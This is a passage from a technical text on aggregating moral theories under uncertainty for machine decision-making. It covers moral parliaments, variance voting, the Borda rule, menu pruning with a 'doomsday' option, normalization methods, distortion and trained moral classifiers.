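MEC chooses A. In a parliament of 100 delegates, both parties would gain from a deal in which 88 delegates vote for the compromise and 12 for A. Under the lottery the delegates expect, the deal would raise theory 1's expected score from 60 to 60.4 and theory 2's from 40 to 48.4. But the option with the most votes wins, so the compromise is chosen and theory 1 scores 55, less than its expected score of 60 from the lottery without a deal. The delegates' stipulated ignorance of how the winner is chosen therefore affects the result.

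Newberry and Ord suggest that some parliaments could even choose a compromise worth 45 on both theories, which MEC would reject at any credences and any exchange rate. Under proportional-chances voting, delegates would choose this compromise only if they were averse to risk, and the designer would have to decide how averse. With equal credences, the lottery between A and B has an expected score of 50 for each side, so delegates who maximize their expected scores have no reason to accept 45.

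A parliament resists fanaticism because a theory gets no extra delegates for assigning enormous scores. It is also sensitive to stakes when it considers several decisions together, since a theory's delegates can trade votes on a minor matter for votes on one that is more important by that theory's scores. Newberry and Ord think that people may find it easier to imagine such a debate than to calculate expected choiceworthiness. A machine benefits less, because it needs every theory's assessment of every option before the bargaining can begin, as well as an explicit model of the bargaining, which Newberry and Ord do not fully specify.

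They also concede that a parliament can produce cycles like the one among Jason's job applicants, but they think cycles are nearly unavoidable for any rule that avoids fanaticism. Nick Beckstead showed that every approach to uncertainty about facts is reckless about tiny chances of enormous value, too timid about them, or intransitive, and they expect the same of approaches to moral uncertainty.

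Another difficulty is deciding how much a parliament should consider at once. If it considers each decision separately, the delegates can't concede one in exchange for another, and the decisions together may be worse on every theory than another available sequence. If it considers all of them together, this problem disappears, but the agenda becomes unmanageable. A machine that plans 20 steps ahead might have to put a trillion plans before its delegates. Newberry and Ord recommend the common-sense approach of convening the parliament for well-defined choices with significant moral stakes.

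## Comparing fewer options

A planner that faces a trillion plans can score only a tiny fraction of them. Programs usually cope by pruning, which means discarding most of the options early, by a quick test or at random, and applying the aggregation rule to the rest. Under variance voting and the Borda rule, pruning can change the choice even if the program keeps the option it would have chosen from the full set. Both rules set each theory's scale from the options being compared, so an option that nobody would choose can still affect the result.

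In the running example, variance voting chooses B from the full menu of four. If the program first discards C and D, each theory's scores for A and B become +1 and −1, or 0 if it is indifferent. T1, with a credence of 0.5, prefers A. T2, with 0.3, prefers B, and T3 is indifferent. A therefore wins with a score of 0.2 to B's −0.2. Measured on the full menu, the loss is 0.58, the same as under My Favourite Theory, even though this program used all three theories. B would still have won if only C or only D had been discarded, so a designer who tested the removals one at a time would have missed the error.

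### The doomsday option

In a more dramatic example, Ecoffet and Lehman add a third action to the trolley problem, a "doomsday" that harms a huge number of people. The table uses their scores for a case with five people on the track. Utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and deontology 0.4.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian, rescaled | Deontological, rescaled | Variance voting |
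|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | −1 | −1 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Doomsday | −300 | −10 | −1.41 | −1.41 | −1.41 |

Without doomsday, there are only two options, and switching wins by 0.4 because the more credible theory ranks it higher. When doomsday is included as a third option, doing nothing wins by about 0.07. Utilitarianism would then need a credence of about 89 per cent for switching to win, instead of anything over 50 per cent.

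Including doomsday stretches both theories' scales, but the utilitarian scale far more. On the utilitarian view, switching and doing nothing are 4 points apart before rescaling, and doomsday is about 75 times that far below both. On the deontological view, doomsday is only about ten times as far below them as they are from each other. After rescaling, the gap between switching and doing nothing shrinks from 2 to 0.03 on the utilitarian view, but only to 0.22 on the deontological view. If deontology had scored doomsday at −75, the two scales would have stretched about equally and switching would still have won, though by only 0.006.

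It is hard to see why listing a terrible option should decide whether a robot diverts a trolley. One could argue that four extra people harmed is a small matter next to 300, and that without a common scale the program has nothing else to compare them with. But a real machine always has terrible options, such as a delivery robot driving into a crowd, and whether the program lists them depends on how the programmer wrote the code that generates options.

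Ecoffet and Lehman also trained agents on the problem in a small grid world, with between one and ten people on the track, and mapped their behaviour across 300 divisions of credence and 300 values for the number of people. In many cases, adding the doomsday action made the agent do nothing instead of switching, although the agent never triggered doomsday. They ran each variant once and reported maps instead of rates, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect better than its size. It does show that averaging each theory's variance over many situations didn't prevent the reversal when doomsday was also an available action in those situations.

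An obvious repair is to delete doomsday before computing the variances, since both theories rank it last. Ecoffet and Lehman reply that the program would have to keep doomsday if a third theory favoured it, even one with a small credence. Suppose the designer moves 0.001 of credence from utilitarianism to a theory that scores doomsday at 1 and the other two options at 0. Before the change, the program deletes doomsday and switches. Afterwards it has to keep doomsday, and doing nothing wins by 0.07. Adding a theory that has a thousandth of the credence, and scores switching and doing nothing equally, therefore changes which of the two the program chooses.

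Deletion also saves little computation. The program generally has to assess an option under every theory to establish that they all rank it below some other option, and pruning was supposed to avoid that work.

### The same reversal with rankings

The Borda rule ignores the size of the scores, but adding a third option can still change its choice. Doomsday doesn't change it in that example, because both theories rank doomsday last and it adds the same amount to the other two options. A different third option does. Let N be doing nothing and then walking away from the injured. Utilitarianism (0.6) ranks the options switch, nothing, N, while deontology (0.4) ranks them nothing, N, switch.

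Without N, switching wins by 0.2 to −0.2. With N, switching beats two options under utilitarianism and loses to two under deontology, so it scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. Doing nothing scores 0 under utilitarianism and 2 under deontology, so it wins with 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Both theories rank N below doing nothing, so no sensible rule would choose it. Adding N only widens the gap between doing nothing and switching in the deontological ranking.

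More options like N make this worse. If the menu has *m* of them, doing nothing wins whenever deontology has a credence above 1/(*m* + 2). One such option lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3, and nine lower it to 1/11. A plan generator that produces many variations on the same bad idea would let whichever theory ranks them between the two serious contenders decide the outcome. If the variations are morally identical, the program can apply the remedy from variance voting and make them share the measure of a single option. That remedy doesn't help when the variations are morally different, and even one N is enough to reverse the choice.

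MacAskill and colleagues find a similar reversal in Jason's hiring decision. With all three applicants, C has a Borda score of 0.2, A has 0 and B has −0.2. If A withdraws, B beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. So B, who came last of three, gets the job because an applicant who would have lost anyway dropped out. A program that shortlisted two applicants to save time would also switch from C to B if it left out A.

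### Sampled menus

When the menu is too long to list, a program may score a random sample of it. Suppose a robot has millions of plans. Just under half have the scores of switching, just under half have the scores of doing nothing, and one in 1,000 is catastrophic, with the scores of doomsday. A random sample of 50 plans contains no catastrophic plan with probability

0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The standard deviations of the utilitarian and deontological scores are 9.6 and 0.58 over the full menu, but 2 and 0.5 in an evenly divided sample with no catastrophe. The sample therefore gives utilitarianism nearly five times the influence it has on the full menu, and deontology only about 1.2 times. Doing nothing wins by 0.44 on the full menu, whereas switching wins by 0.4 in the sample. Judged by its own full rule, the robot makes the wrong choice about 95 per cent of the time.

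A sample that happens to include a catastrophic plan also gives the wrong scale. One such plan in a sample of 50 makes up 2 per cent of it, 20 times the true share. The utilitarian standard deviation rises to about 42, so utilitarianism gets less than a quarter of its proper influence. The estimated variance is nearly right on average over many samples, but almost no single sample of this size gives an estimate close to the true variance. The robot would need a sample of about 3,000 plans to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one catastrophic plan.

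If the designer knows how common catastrophic plans are, the program can save computation by deliberately adding one to the sample and giving it a measure of 0.001, with the other plans sharing the rest. But the verdict is then sensitive to that number, which nobody is likely to know precisely.

Another option is to measure spread as the average distance of a theory's scores from their median. Because the distances aren't squared, this measure is less affected by extreme scores. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe it in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, which covers how to put theories on one scale using only the statistics of their scores. The table shows how much credence utilitarianism needs for switching to win in the robot's case.

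| Share of plans that are catastrophic | Equal variance | Equal average distance from the median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 52% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 64% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 53% |
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 68% |

This is a considerable advantage for a machine that samples its options. If one plan in 1,000 is catastrophic, a sample that misses all such plans underestimates the utilitarian spread by about 13 per cent using the median-based measure, compared with nearly 80 per cent using the standard deviation. However, the median-based measure has a weaker claim to equal say. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord can derive it from one of their two precise definitions of equal say, but only variance follows from both. A designer who found just one of the two definitions convincing might reasonably accept the weaker claim.

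No statistic fully removes the dependence on the menu. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that any method of this kind that satisfies Pareto and isn't a dictatorship must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, as one would expect from Arrow's theorem.

### Narrow and wide normalization

The methods described so far calculate a new scale for each menu. Philosophers, following Amartya Sen, call this narrow normalization. Wide (or broad) normalization sets one scale across all the options or decisions an agent could face, so pruning the current menu can't change the scale.

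MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version, partly for practical reasons. To compute a wide Borda score for a restaurant dinner, Alice's program would need to know what share of all conceivable options are worse. They admit that the narrow version fails Jason's test and that someone could reasonably switch to the wide version because of it. But they answer the two usual arguments for caring about the test. The first is that an agent whose choices go in circles will pay for a series of swaps that leaves it worse off, and they cite recent work that disputes this. The second is the worry about misreported preferences, which they say doesn't apply to moral theories.

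These replies may be adequate for a person choosing among three options, but they don't address why menu independence matters for a machine with limited computing power. Without menu independence, the program can't determine whether an option it discarded before scoring would have changed the outcome.

MacAskill and Ord, two of the book's three authors, take the other side in their paper with Cotton-Barratt. They prove that every narrow method of this statistical kind can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate decisions. They count this as a reason to reject narrow normalization, though not necessarily a decisive one.

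Their own wide version averages each theory's variance over the menus the agent might face, weighted by how probable each menu is before the agent knows anything about its situation. One reason for not using all conceivable options is that many theories score an option partly by what else is available, so an option has no single score outside a particular menu. Another is that the variance over all conceivable options may be infinite, in which case it can't be equalized. This happens, for example, if a theory scores worlds by their total population and worlds with ten times as many people are only ten times rarer among the conceivable options.

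Keeping the full-menu scale for a smaller choice gives up equal say within that decision. If the robot with one catastrophic plan in 1,000 uses this scale for an ordinary choice between switching and doing nothing, each point of credence in deontology counts about four times as much as a point in utilitarianism. The two theories have equal variance over all the robot's decisions, but most of utilitarianism's influence concerns disasters that the robot was never going to cause. If equal say is meant to keep the procedure neutral between theories, a utilitarian who lost nearly every ordinary decision could reasonably object.

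### Storing the scale

A machine with a known job can do better than a person who tries to imagine every option. Its designer can collect a large set of typical decisions, compute each theory's average variance over them once, and store the result. The machine then scores an option as

S(a) = Σ C(t) · Wₜ(a) / sₜ

where sₜ is the stored standard deviation for theory *t*. The means drop out because they would add the same amount to every option.

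Suppose the reference set contains 10,000 decisions with 20 options each, and scoring one option under one of five theories takes a tenth of a second. The designer calibrates the machine before switching it on, which takes a million scores, or about 28 hours. After that, the machine needs only five scores to evaluate each new option and doesn't have to score the rest of the menu. Ecoffet and Lehman similarly set their agent's scale from the situations it meets during training.

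A stored scale can work badly when a machine faces decisions unlike those in its reference set. For example, a warehouse robot's decisions might seldom affect anyone's welfare, so that its stored standard deviations are 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. If its owner moves it to a hospital, where it faces the trolley problem with five people on the track, the utilitarian gap between switching and doing nothing is 4/0.1 = 40 and the deontological gap is 1/0.5 = 2. Switching then wins even if utilitarianism has a credence of only 5 per cent, so utilitarianism swamps deontology, which the rule was meant to prevent. The designer could recalibrate the robot for the hospital, but weights that change between decisions can violate Pareto, as they did in the example of the dam, the road and the mine.

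The remaining remedy is to keep the narrow rule but compute the scale, meaning each theory's mean and standard deviation, from the whole menu before dropping any options. This gives the same choice as the full rule if the winner survives the pruning, but it saves almost no time unless the scores used to set the scale are rougher than those used for the final choice. For example, fully scoring a thousand options under five theories, with 100 possible outcomes per option, takes about 14 hours. If the program sets the scale from one outcome per option and then fully scores only the 20 most promising options, it finishes in about 25 minutes. However, using a single random outcome exaggerates the spread because it adds luck to the real differences between options, and the exaggeration is greatest for theories whose scores depend heavily on luck.

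| Procedure | Computation | Equal say within one decision | Menu independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune, then rescale | Only the surviving options | Yes, on the shortened menu | No |
| Rescale, then prune | Every option under every theory, at least roughly | Yes, on the full menu | No, but pruning is safe |
| Rescale over all conceivable options | Impossible to do exactly | No | Yes, if the scores themselves don't depend on the menu |
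| Stored scale | A large calculation in advance, then only the options examined | No, only on average over the reference set | Yes, until the designer changes the scale |

For a machine that makes many similar decisions, the stored scale seems the best of these methods. It is the only one that lets the program skip options safely without scoring them first. The designer can watch for its main fault by checking whether scores in use still have the same spread as those used for calibration. A machine that makes a few unusual and important decisions has no good reference set, and it probably has time to score every option.

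### When pruning is harmless

MEC on a common scale avoids these problems because an option's total depends only on its own scores. Szabo and colleagues' firefighting robot could drop rooms from a longer list and still make the same choice, as long as the best option remained. The same is true of their median and trimmed mean, which also use only an option's own scores. A designer who has a common scale but worries about fanaticism can therefore use the median and still remove options in this way.

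If the best option is left out, the loss is the difference between its score and that of the best remaining option. A random sample of 50 plans has a 92 per cent chance of including one from the top 5 per cent. This is good enough if the top plans score about the same. If one plan in 1,000 is far better than the others, the sample misses every such plan 95 per cent of the time, and the loss is large. Leaving out catastrophic plans causes no loss under MEC.

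Fixed scores also let the program discard an option before it has finished scoring it. Suppose Alice's program has a stored upper limit of 24 points for any option on the demanding view. With a credence of 0.3, that view can add at most 7.2 to an option's total. The four nets have a total of 8.6. Any other option that scores below 2 on the partial view can't reach that total, so the program can drop it without computing its score on the demanding view. A stored scale allows the same shortcut, but narrow variance voting doesn't, because it needs the dropped option's missing score to compute the scale.

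With one kind of theory, discarding an option can change the scores of the others even under MEC. Some theories hold that it is wrong to save one person if the agent could have saved two with no greater sacrifice. If the program discards the option of saving two, saving one no longer counts as wrong under such a theory. The program should then apply the theory to the full list of options, even if it computes totals for only some of them.

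Bargaining comes close to this kind of safety without a common scale. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat theories as parties to a negotiation and choose the option, or lottery over options, with the largest Nash product. They measure each theory's gains from a disagreement point, the outcome if negotiation fails. The Nash product doesn't require a common unit, so the menu can affect the result only through the disagreement point and the options available.

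In the trolley example, the solution depends heavily on the disagreement point. If that point is each theory's worst available score, the solution is a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of switching, but adding the doomsday option changes it to doing nothing. The menu therefore matters as much as it did under variance voting. If the disagreement point is doing nothing, the solution is always to do nothing, because switching would score lower than no agreement under deontology. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider setting the point at the result of picking a theory at random and following it. That point depends only on each theory's top-ranked option, which the program can find by planning for one theory at a time. It can then discard every other option that the solution doesn't use.

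In this draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than at least one version of MEC. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call it an open question whether bargaining is better or worse than MEC with a scale derived from the structure of the theories' scores.

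## Using rankings or rough scores instead of precise values

A machine can also save computation by evaluating options less precisely while still applying every theory to every option. It can rank the options instead of scoring them, sort them into permitted and forbidden, or take a quick estimate from a trained classifier. Each method can misrepresent a theory, either by discarding what the theory implies about how much better one option is than another, or by adding differences in strength that the theory doesn't contain.

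Ranking options can take more work than scoring them. Sorting 1,000 options by comparing two at a time takes roughly 8,500 comparisons for each moral theory, whereas scoring them takes 1,000 evaluations. Ranking therefore saves time only if comparing two options is more than eight times as fast as scoring one. This might be true when one plan obviously endangers more people than another but the exact numbers are hard to forecast. If a theory only ranks options, the machine has no scores to compute, and the designer has to decide how to combine rankings.

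### The case for the Borda rule

In the running example, T1 ranks the options A, B, D, C, so the Borda rule gives them 3, 1, −1 and −3 points under T1. With the other two theories included, the totals are 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B, −0.6 for C and −0.4 for D. B wins, as it does under variance voting, so the loss is zero.

When a ranking has no ties, each step down it lowers an option's score by 2 points. MacAskill and colleagues support these equal steps with a condition called cancellation. Under this condition, all the options tie if, for every pair, the credence in theories that rank one option above the other equals the credence in theories that rank them the other way round. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in a theory that ranks three options A, B, C and 0.5 in one that ranks them C, B, A. If first place is worth 1 point, second place *s* and last place 0, then A and C each total 0.5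 and B totals *s*. Cancellation requires the three to tie, so *s* must be 0.5, halfway between the values of first and last place.

H. P. Young proved in 1974 that the Borda rule is the only rule that satisfies cancellation and three other conditions. Applied to moral theories, the other three require that the rule treat all options alike, that an agent certain of one theory choose that theory's top option, and that if two assignments of credence select the same option, any mixture of them does too.

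One could object that B should win in this example because it is the natural compromise. MacAskill and colleagues reply that preferring B is a form of risk aversion, which they don't build into MEC either. But this reply depends on second place being worth half as much as first. If one theory scores the options 10, 9 and 0, and the other scores them 0, 9 and 10 on the same scale, B is nearly the best option on both, and an agent with no aversion to risk would choose it, yet the Borda rule still gives a three-way tie.

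### What should happen when a credence rises

Their other main argument for the Borda rule is that it satisfies updating consistency. Suppose a theory prefers A to B, and A is ahead of B overall. If the agent raises its credence in that theory and lowers the others in proportion, A should stay ahead.

The Borda rule always meets this condition. Suppose the agent moves a tenth of its credence to the theory, taking it from all the theories in proportion to their current credences. A's new lead over B is then 0.9 times its old lead plus 0.1 times its lead under that theory. Both terms are positive, so A still leads. The same reasoning applies to any credence-weighted sum of fixed scores, including MEC and variance voting.

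Rules based on pairwise majorities can fail this condition. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jane, a military commander who has to take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), go in moderately armed (C) or equip her soldiers with much heavier weapons (D). New arguments then raise her credence in the strictest non-consequentialist view from 1/16 to 5/20.

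| View | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/20 | A, B, C, D |
| Consequentialism that disregards enemy soldiers | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, B, C |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, C, B |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | 4/20 | B, C, D, A |
| Strict non-consequentialism | 1/16 | 5/20 | C, D, B, A |

The Simpson–Kramer method chooses the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest.

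| Option | Worst defeat before | Worst defeat after | Borda score before | Borda score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.63 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Simpson–Kramer switches from D to B, although the strict view, the only one to gain credence, ranks D above B. The cause is that the strict view also ranks C above D and B above A. Its extra credence therefore makes D's worst defeat, by C, larger, and B's worst defeat, by A, smaller. The Borda rule switches from A, which the strict view ranks last, to D, which it ranks second. (The book's own calculation gives the strict view too little weight after the change and so puts B second instead of C, but D still comes first.)

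MacAskill and colleagues cite a proof by Hervé Moulin that every rule of this kind can fail in the same way if it always selects an option that beats all the others in pairwise votes. They report that only scoring rules satisfy updating consistency among the plausible voting systems usually discussed. Scoring rules give each place in a ranking a fixed number of points.

### Tarsney's objections

Tarsney objects that the Borda rule doesn't take merely ordinal theories seriously, because it turns their rankings into scores. Such a theory might rank murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone, without specifying the size of either gap or whether the two are equal. The Borda rule makes them equal by giving consecutive ranks evenly spaced scores.

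Tarsney develops the point in a later paper, *Vive la Différence?*, where he points out that infinitely many sets of numbers fit any ranking and that a theory that only ranks options gives no reason to prefer one set to another. He admits that it is hard to prove a choice arbitrary, because someone can always argue for it, and that the arguments for the Borda rule are better than most. For example, it is the only scoring rule that never selects an option that loses every pairwise contest.

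A designer can satisfy updating consistency in two ways. One is to follow a single theory, which requires no invented numbers but makes that theory a dictator. The other is to combine the theories using a scoring rule or something like it, which requires choosing step sizes. Equal steps are the least biased choice, but the resulting numbers are still a convention rather than a measurement.

Tarsney's alternative, the uncovered set, avoids inventing step sizes. It excludes an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats. Tarsney says this mostly avoids MacAskill's objection to pairwise methods, and it does avoid the objection in Jane's case. Before the new arguments, the set excludes only C. Afterwards, it excludes only B and again includes C, which the strict view ranks first. The drawback for a machine is that the method still leaves three of Jane's four options.

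Ties can also distort a theory's influence when a program rescales Borda scores to equal variance, as MacAskill and colleagues recommend when only some of the theories are ordinal. In Tarsney's example, ten theories rank a million options and agree that only 100 are serious candidates. Nine theories rank the bad options individually, while the tenth treats them as equal. The tenth theory's Borda scores have a much smaller spread, so rescaling stretches them. One step among the serious candidates then counts about 58 times as much under the tenth theory as under any of the others.

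Tarsney's claim that the tenth theory's favourite is then guaranteed to win, even if the theory has only 1 per cent of the credence, is too strong. The other nine theories would still win by 0.99 to 0.58 if they all ranked the candidates in the opposite order. But a program that saves time by not sorting the bad options under one theory would unintentionally give that theory much more influence.

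### What a ranking can hide

Suppose T1 in the running example scored B at 2 instead of 9. Its ranking would still be A, B, D, C, so the Borda rule would still choose B. But B would now be a poor option under T1, which has half the credence. Variance voting would score A at 0.22, C at 0.11, B at −0.10 and D at −0.23, so B would come third out of four, with a loss of 0.32.

The loss can be far greater when the theories share a common scale. Tarsney imagines an agent who has a credence of 0.49 in a view that values only pleasure and 0.49 in a view that also values beauty. Both views agree about the value of pleasure, so it can serve as the common unit. Option 2 is better by 1 point on the first view, and option 1 is better by 100 on the second. The remaining 0.02 is in a third view, which only ranks the options and puts option 2 first. A program that uses only rankings chooses option 2 by 0.51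 to 0.49. MEC over the two views with scores chooses option 1 by 49 to 0.49.

Almost nobody handles factual uncertainty by using rankings alone. Tarsney notes that someone who considered only which option was more likely to be best would drink a cup of coffee with a 49 per cent chance of being poisoned. If a machine computes expected values over facts but only counts rankings over moral theories, that difference needs some justification.

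Rankings can also lead to a bad series of choices, as with the dam, the road and the mine. In a similar example from Tarsney, a machine that follows the rankings in three decisions ends up with 2 points under every theory, although the opposite choices would have given it 10.

### Distortion

In 2006 the computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion, a measure of how badly a ranking-based rule can do. It is based on the ratio of the highest total score of any option to the total score of the option the rule selects. Distortion is the largest this ratio can be for any scores that fit the rankings.

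Distortion is a ratio, so it only makes sense if the scores have a meaningful zero, and without further limits it is infinite. Suppose two equally credible theories disagree about A and B, and the rule selects A. One theory might prefer B by a million points while the other prefers A by only one. Researchers therefore often assume that each theory distributes the same total, say 1 point, over the available options and gives no negative scores. Leicht's fixed-sum method uses the same assumption.

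Even then, no rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a good result. Suppose three theories have equal credence. They rank A, B and C first respectively, and all of them rank D second. There are two possibilities:

- If the rule selects D, each theory might give nearly all its points to its favourite. D's total would then be close to 0, while each favourite would have about 1/3, so there is no limit to the ratio.
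- If the rule selects A, the theory that favours A might give 1/4 to every option, while the other two divide their points equally between their favourites and D. A's total would be 1/12 and D's would be 5/12, five times as much. The same applies to B and C.

With four options, every rule that selects a single option from rankings alone therefore has a distortion of at least 5. Extending the example to *m* options, with *m* − 1 theories that agree only on second place, raises the minimum to

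1 + *m*(*m* − 2)/2

For 20 options, this is 181. The loss comes from missing information, so more computing power can reduce it only if the theories have scores that the program didn't compute.

The Borda rule selects D in this example, so its distortion has no limit. My Favourite Option, which counts only first places, has limited distortion. With *m* options, its winner comes first under theories that together have at least 1/*m* of the credence, and each of those theories gives its favourite at least 1/*m* of a point. The winner's total is therefore at least 1/*m*². No option's total can exceed 1, so the distortion is at most *m*², or 16 for four options.

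This doesn't make My Favourite Option the better rule, because choosing one of the four options uniformly at random has an even better guarantee. The options' totals add up to 1, so a random choice has an expected total of 1/4, and the best option's total can be at most four times that. Distortion measures only how a rule performs on the most unfavourable scores, and a designer who minimized it would sometimes replace a sensible rule with a lottery. It is more useful for showing which information is missing. In the example, the only missing information is whether D scores nearly as high as the theories' favourites or close to zero.

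### Permitted, forbidden and ambiguous

Two grades can supply that information. Suppose each theory in the running example permits the options in the upper half of its range of scores and forbids the rest. T1 permits A and B, T2 permits B, C and D, and T3 permits only C. If the program adds up the credence in the theories that permit each option, B wins with 0.8, A and C get 0.5 each, and D gets 0.3. If T1 instead scores B at 2, it forbids B, and A and C tie at 0.5. The loss is zero for A and 0.11 for C, so either is better than the Borda rule's choice. The two grades contain less detail than a full ranking, but they distinguish a close second from a distant one.

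The result depends on the cutoff between permitted and forbidden options. If each theory permits only its best options, T1 forbids B even when B scores 9. A and C then tie at 0.5, B drops to 0.3, and the loss is at least 0.53.

Some theories only classify acts as permissible or forbidden. Tarsney's example is an extreme libertarian view on which morality consists entirely of inviolable constraints, and all acts that respect them are equally acceptable. He suggests that a moral theory may only have to identify the permissible options. A designer could put every theory into this form, but that would discard the scores that other theories provide. To keep those scores, Tarsney tentatively recommends first combining the theories whose scores can be compared with each other, then using a voting method to combine the result with the theories that only permit or forbid.

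He illustrates the procedure with Betty, who can stop a runaway truck from killing five people only by destroying it, which would kill its innocent driver and ruin its cargo of great art.

| Theory | Credence | Destroy the truck | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure matters | 0.30 | −30 | −100 |
| Pleasure and beauty matter | 0.30 | −230 | −100 |
| Deontology that permits killing innocent threats | 0.25 | Permitted | Forbidden |
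| Deontology that forbids it | 0.15 | Forbidden | Permitted |

If every theory votes separately, destroying the truck wins by 0.55 to 0.45. In Tarsney's procedure, the first two theories together give −78 for destroying the truck and −60 for doing nothing. Their combined credence of 0.6 therefore goes to doing nothing, which wins by 0.75 to 0.25.

This method uses the scores without inventing any for the deontological theories, but, like other stepwise procedures, it gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one. If destroying the truck scored −171 under the second theory, doing nothing would still win by 0.75 to 0.25, but at −169, destroying it would win by 0.85 to 0.15. MacAskill and colleagues reject stepwise procedures because they can violate updating consistency, and Tarsney regards his version as only the least bad of the approaches he considers.

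*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (Kuilman, Andriamahery, Jonker and colleagues, 2023) classified choices in the Moral Machine dilemmas about self-driving cars as respecting, violating or ambiguous under each of six principles, which were three forms of utilitarianism and three of deontology. The data came from 51,122 respondents who had each answered 13 dilemmas. The share of a respondent's choices that followed a principle served as that person's credence in it. These credences determined how many of 100 imaginary delegates represented each principle, and the delegates voted on every dilemma by majority, by the Borda rule or by following the largest group.

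Each dilemma had only two options, so the Borda rule differed from majority voting mainly by letting delegates award 0 points when their principle was ambiguous. Kuilman and colleagues counted how many principles each decision respected and violated. The Borda rule appeared to do well on average, but the counts varied widely between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one principle out of six. The researchers declined to say whether the rule's advantage was statistically significant, because they thought the question would be misleading.

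This caution is justified because the Borda rule maximizes nearly the same quantity as the count. If the delegates were divided equally among the six principles, the Borda rule would always choose the option with the best balance of respected over violated principles. The count also depends on how the designer divides the list. Saving more people can satisfy three utilitarian principles at once, so one consideration may count three times. The list had no principle for virtue ethics because it was too difficult to formalize.

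The formalization also created precision that wasn't in the data. One principle maximizes the years of life saved, but the dilemmas identified people only as children, adults or seniors. Kuilman and colleagues assigned them ages of 10, 35 and 60 and assumed that everyone would live to 85. Saving a child was therefore worth 75 years and saving a senior 25, so one child counted as much as three seniors. If they had assumed that seniors were 70, one child would have counted as much as five. No voting rule can correct this kind of error, because it occurs before the voting.

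### Scores from trained classifiers

A trained classifier can score an option in a fraction of a second without forecasting its consequences. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* describes an early system that combined three of them. Each was a version of the same language model, small by current standards, fine-tuned on examples of utilitarian, deontological or virtue-based judgments. The utilitarian model produced a score directly, and the deontological model estimated the probability that an act was permissible. The virtue model selected the most probable of 695 words for character traits, and the system scored that word using a stored rating of how positive it was. The system then rescaled the three scores by their standard deviations and added them with equal weight.

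On a test of everyday moral judgments, the combined system agreed with the expected answers 82.3 per cent of the time. The virtue ethics model alone agreed 77.1 per cent of the time, the utilitarian model 76.5 per cent and the deontological model 71.5 per cent. Three doctoral students in philosophy also compared the combined system with Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments. They approved of the combined system's answers on 14 of 16 pairs of acts and Delphi's on 13. All three thought neither system would help an expert in ethics, because neither gave reasons.

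The difference of one answer between the two systems is too small to mean anything. The improvement from 77.1 to 82.3 per cent is more substantial, but combining several imperfect classifiers often improves accuracy, whether or not they represent moral theories. The test also measured agreement with common sense, and according to the paper, models based on theories shouldn't always agree with it. If the system rescaled its scores within each of the 16 pairs, as its formula implies, every theory's scores became +1 and −1, and with equal weights the choice was a majority vote of three models.

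A more basic problem, which the paper acknowledges, is that a probability isn't a degree of choiceworthiness. For theories that only rank options, the paper proposes treating the outputs as rankings. This avoids inventing strengths, but the order may still be wrong. Suppose a deontological classifier assigns a 99 per cent probability to breaking a lunch date on a whim being wrong, and 80 per cent to killing one person to save five being wrong. Ranking the acts by those probabilities makes breaking the date the worse one. Its probability is higher because the case is clearer, even though the act is no more serious under the theory.

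The training examples can also misrepresent a theory. People without specialist training wrote them, and for the utilitarian set they judged the well-being of the person described in a sentence instead of that of everyone affected. A model could learn these examples perfectly and still give the wrong utilitarian score to an act that benefits one person at the expense of others.

If a designer can establish how accurate rough scores are, they can put an upper limit on the loss from using them, which they can't do with rankings. Suppose every rescaled score is within *e* of the correct value. The credences sum to one, so each option's total is also within *e* of its correct value. The machine could overrate its choice by *e* and underrate the best option by *e*, so the loss is at most 2*e*. In the running example, B leads the next-best option by 0.53, so the machine still chooses B if every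 rescaled score is off by as much as 0.26. Each of T1's stored scores, which run from 0 to 10, can therefore be wrong by more than a point without changing the choice.

To find *e* for a classifier, the designer needs correct scores under the theory for a sample of options like those the machine will face. Checking the classifier against everyday judgments can't establish *e*. The average error isn't enough either, because a classifier that is usually accurate can still badly overrate one option, and the machine is most likely to choose that option.

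## Training an agent to balance the theories

Trained classifiers can score a single act quickly, but many moral decisions take several steps, and the value of one step depends on what the machine does next. Reinforcement learning is a standard way to train a program, called an agent, for such tasks. The agent learns by trial and error, usually in a simulation. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts it develops a rule for choosing an action in each situation, called a policy, that earns as much total reward as possible. Many methods estimate the value of each action, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Training can take a long time, but the trained agent chooses almost instantly because it only has to compare these values.

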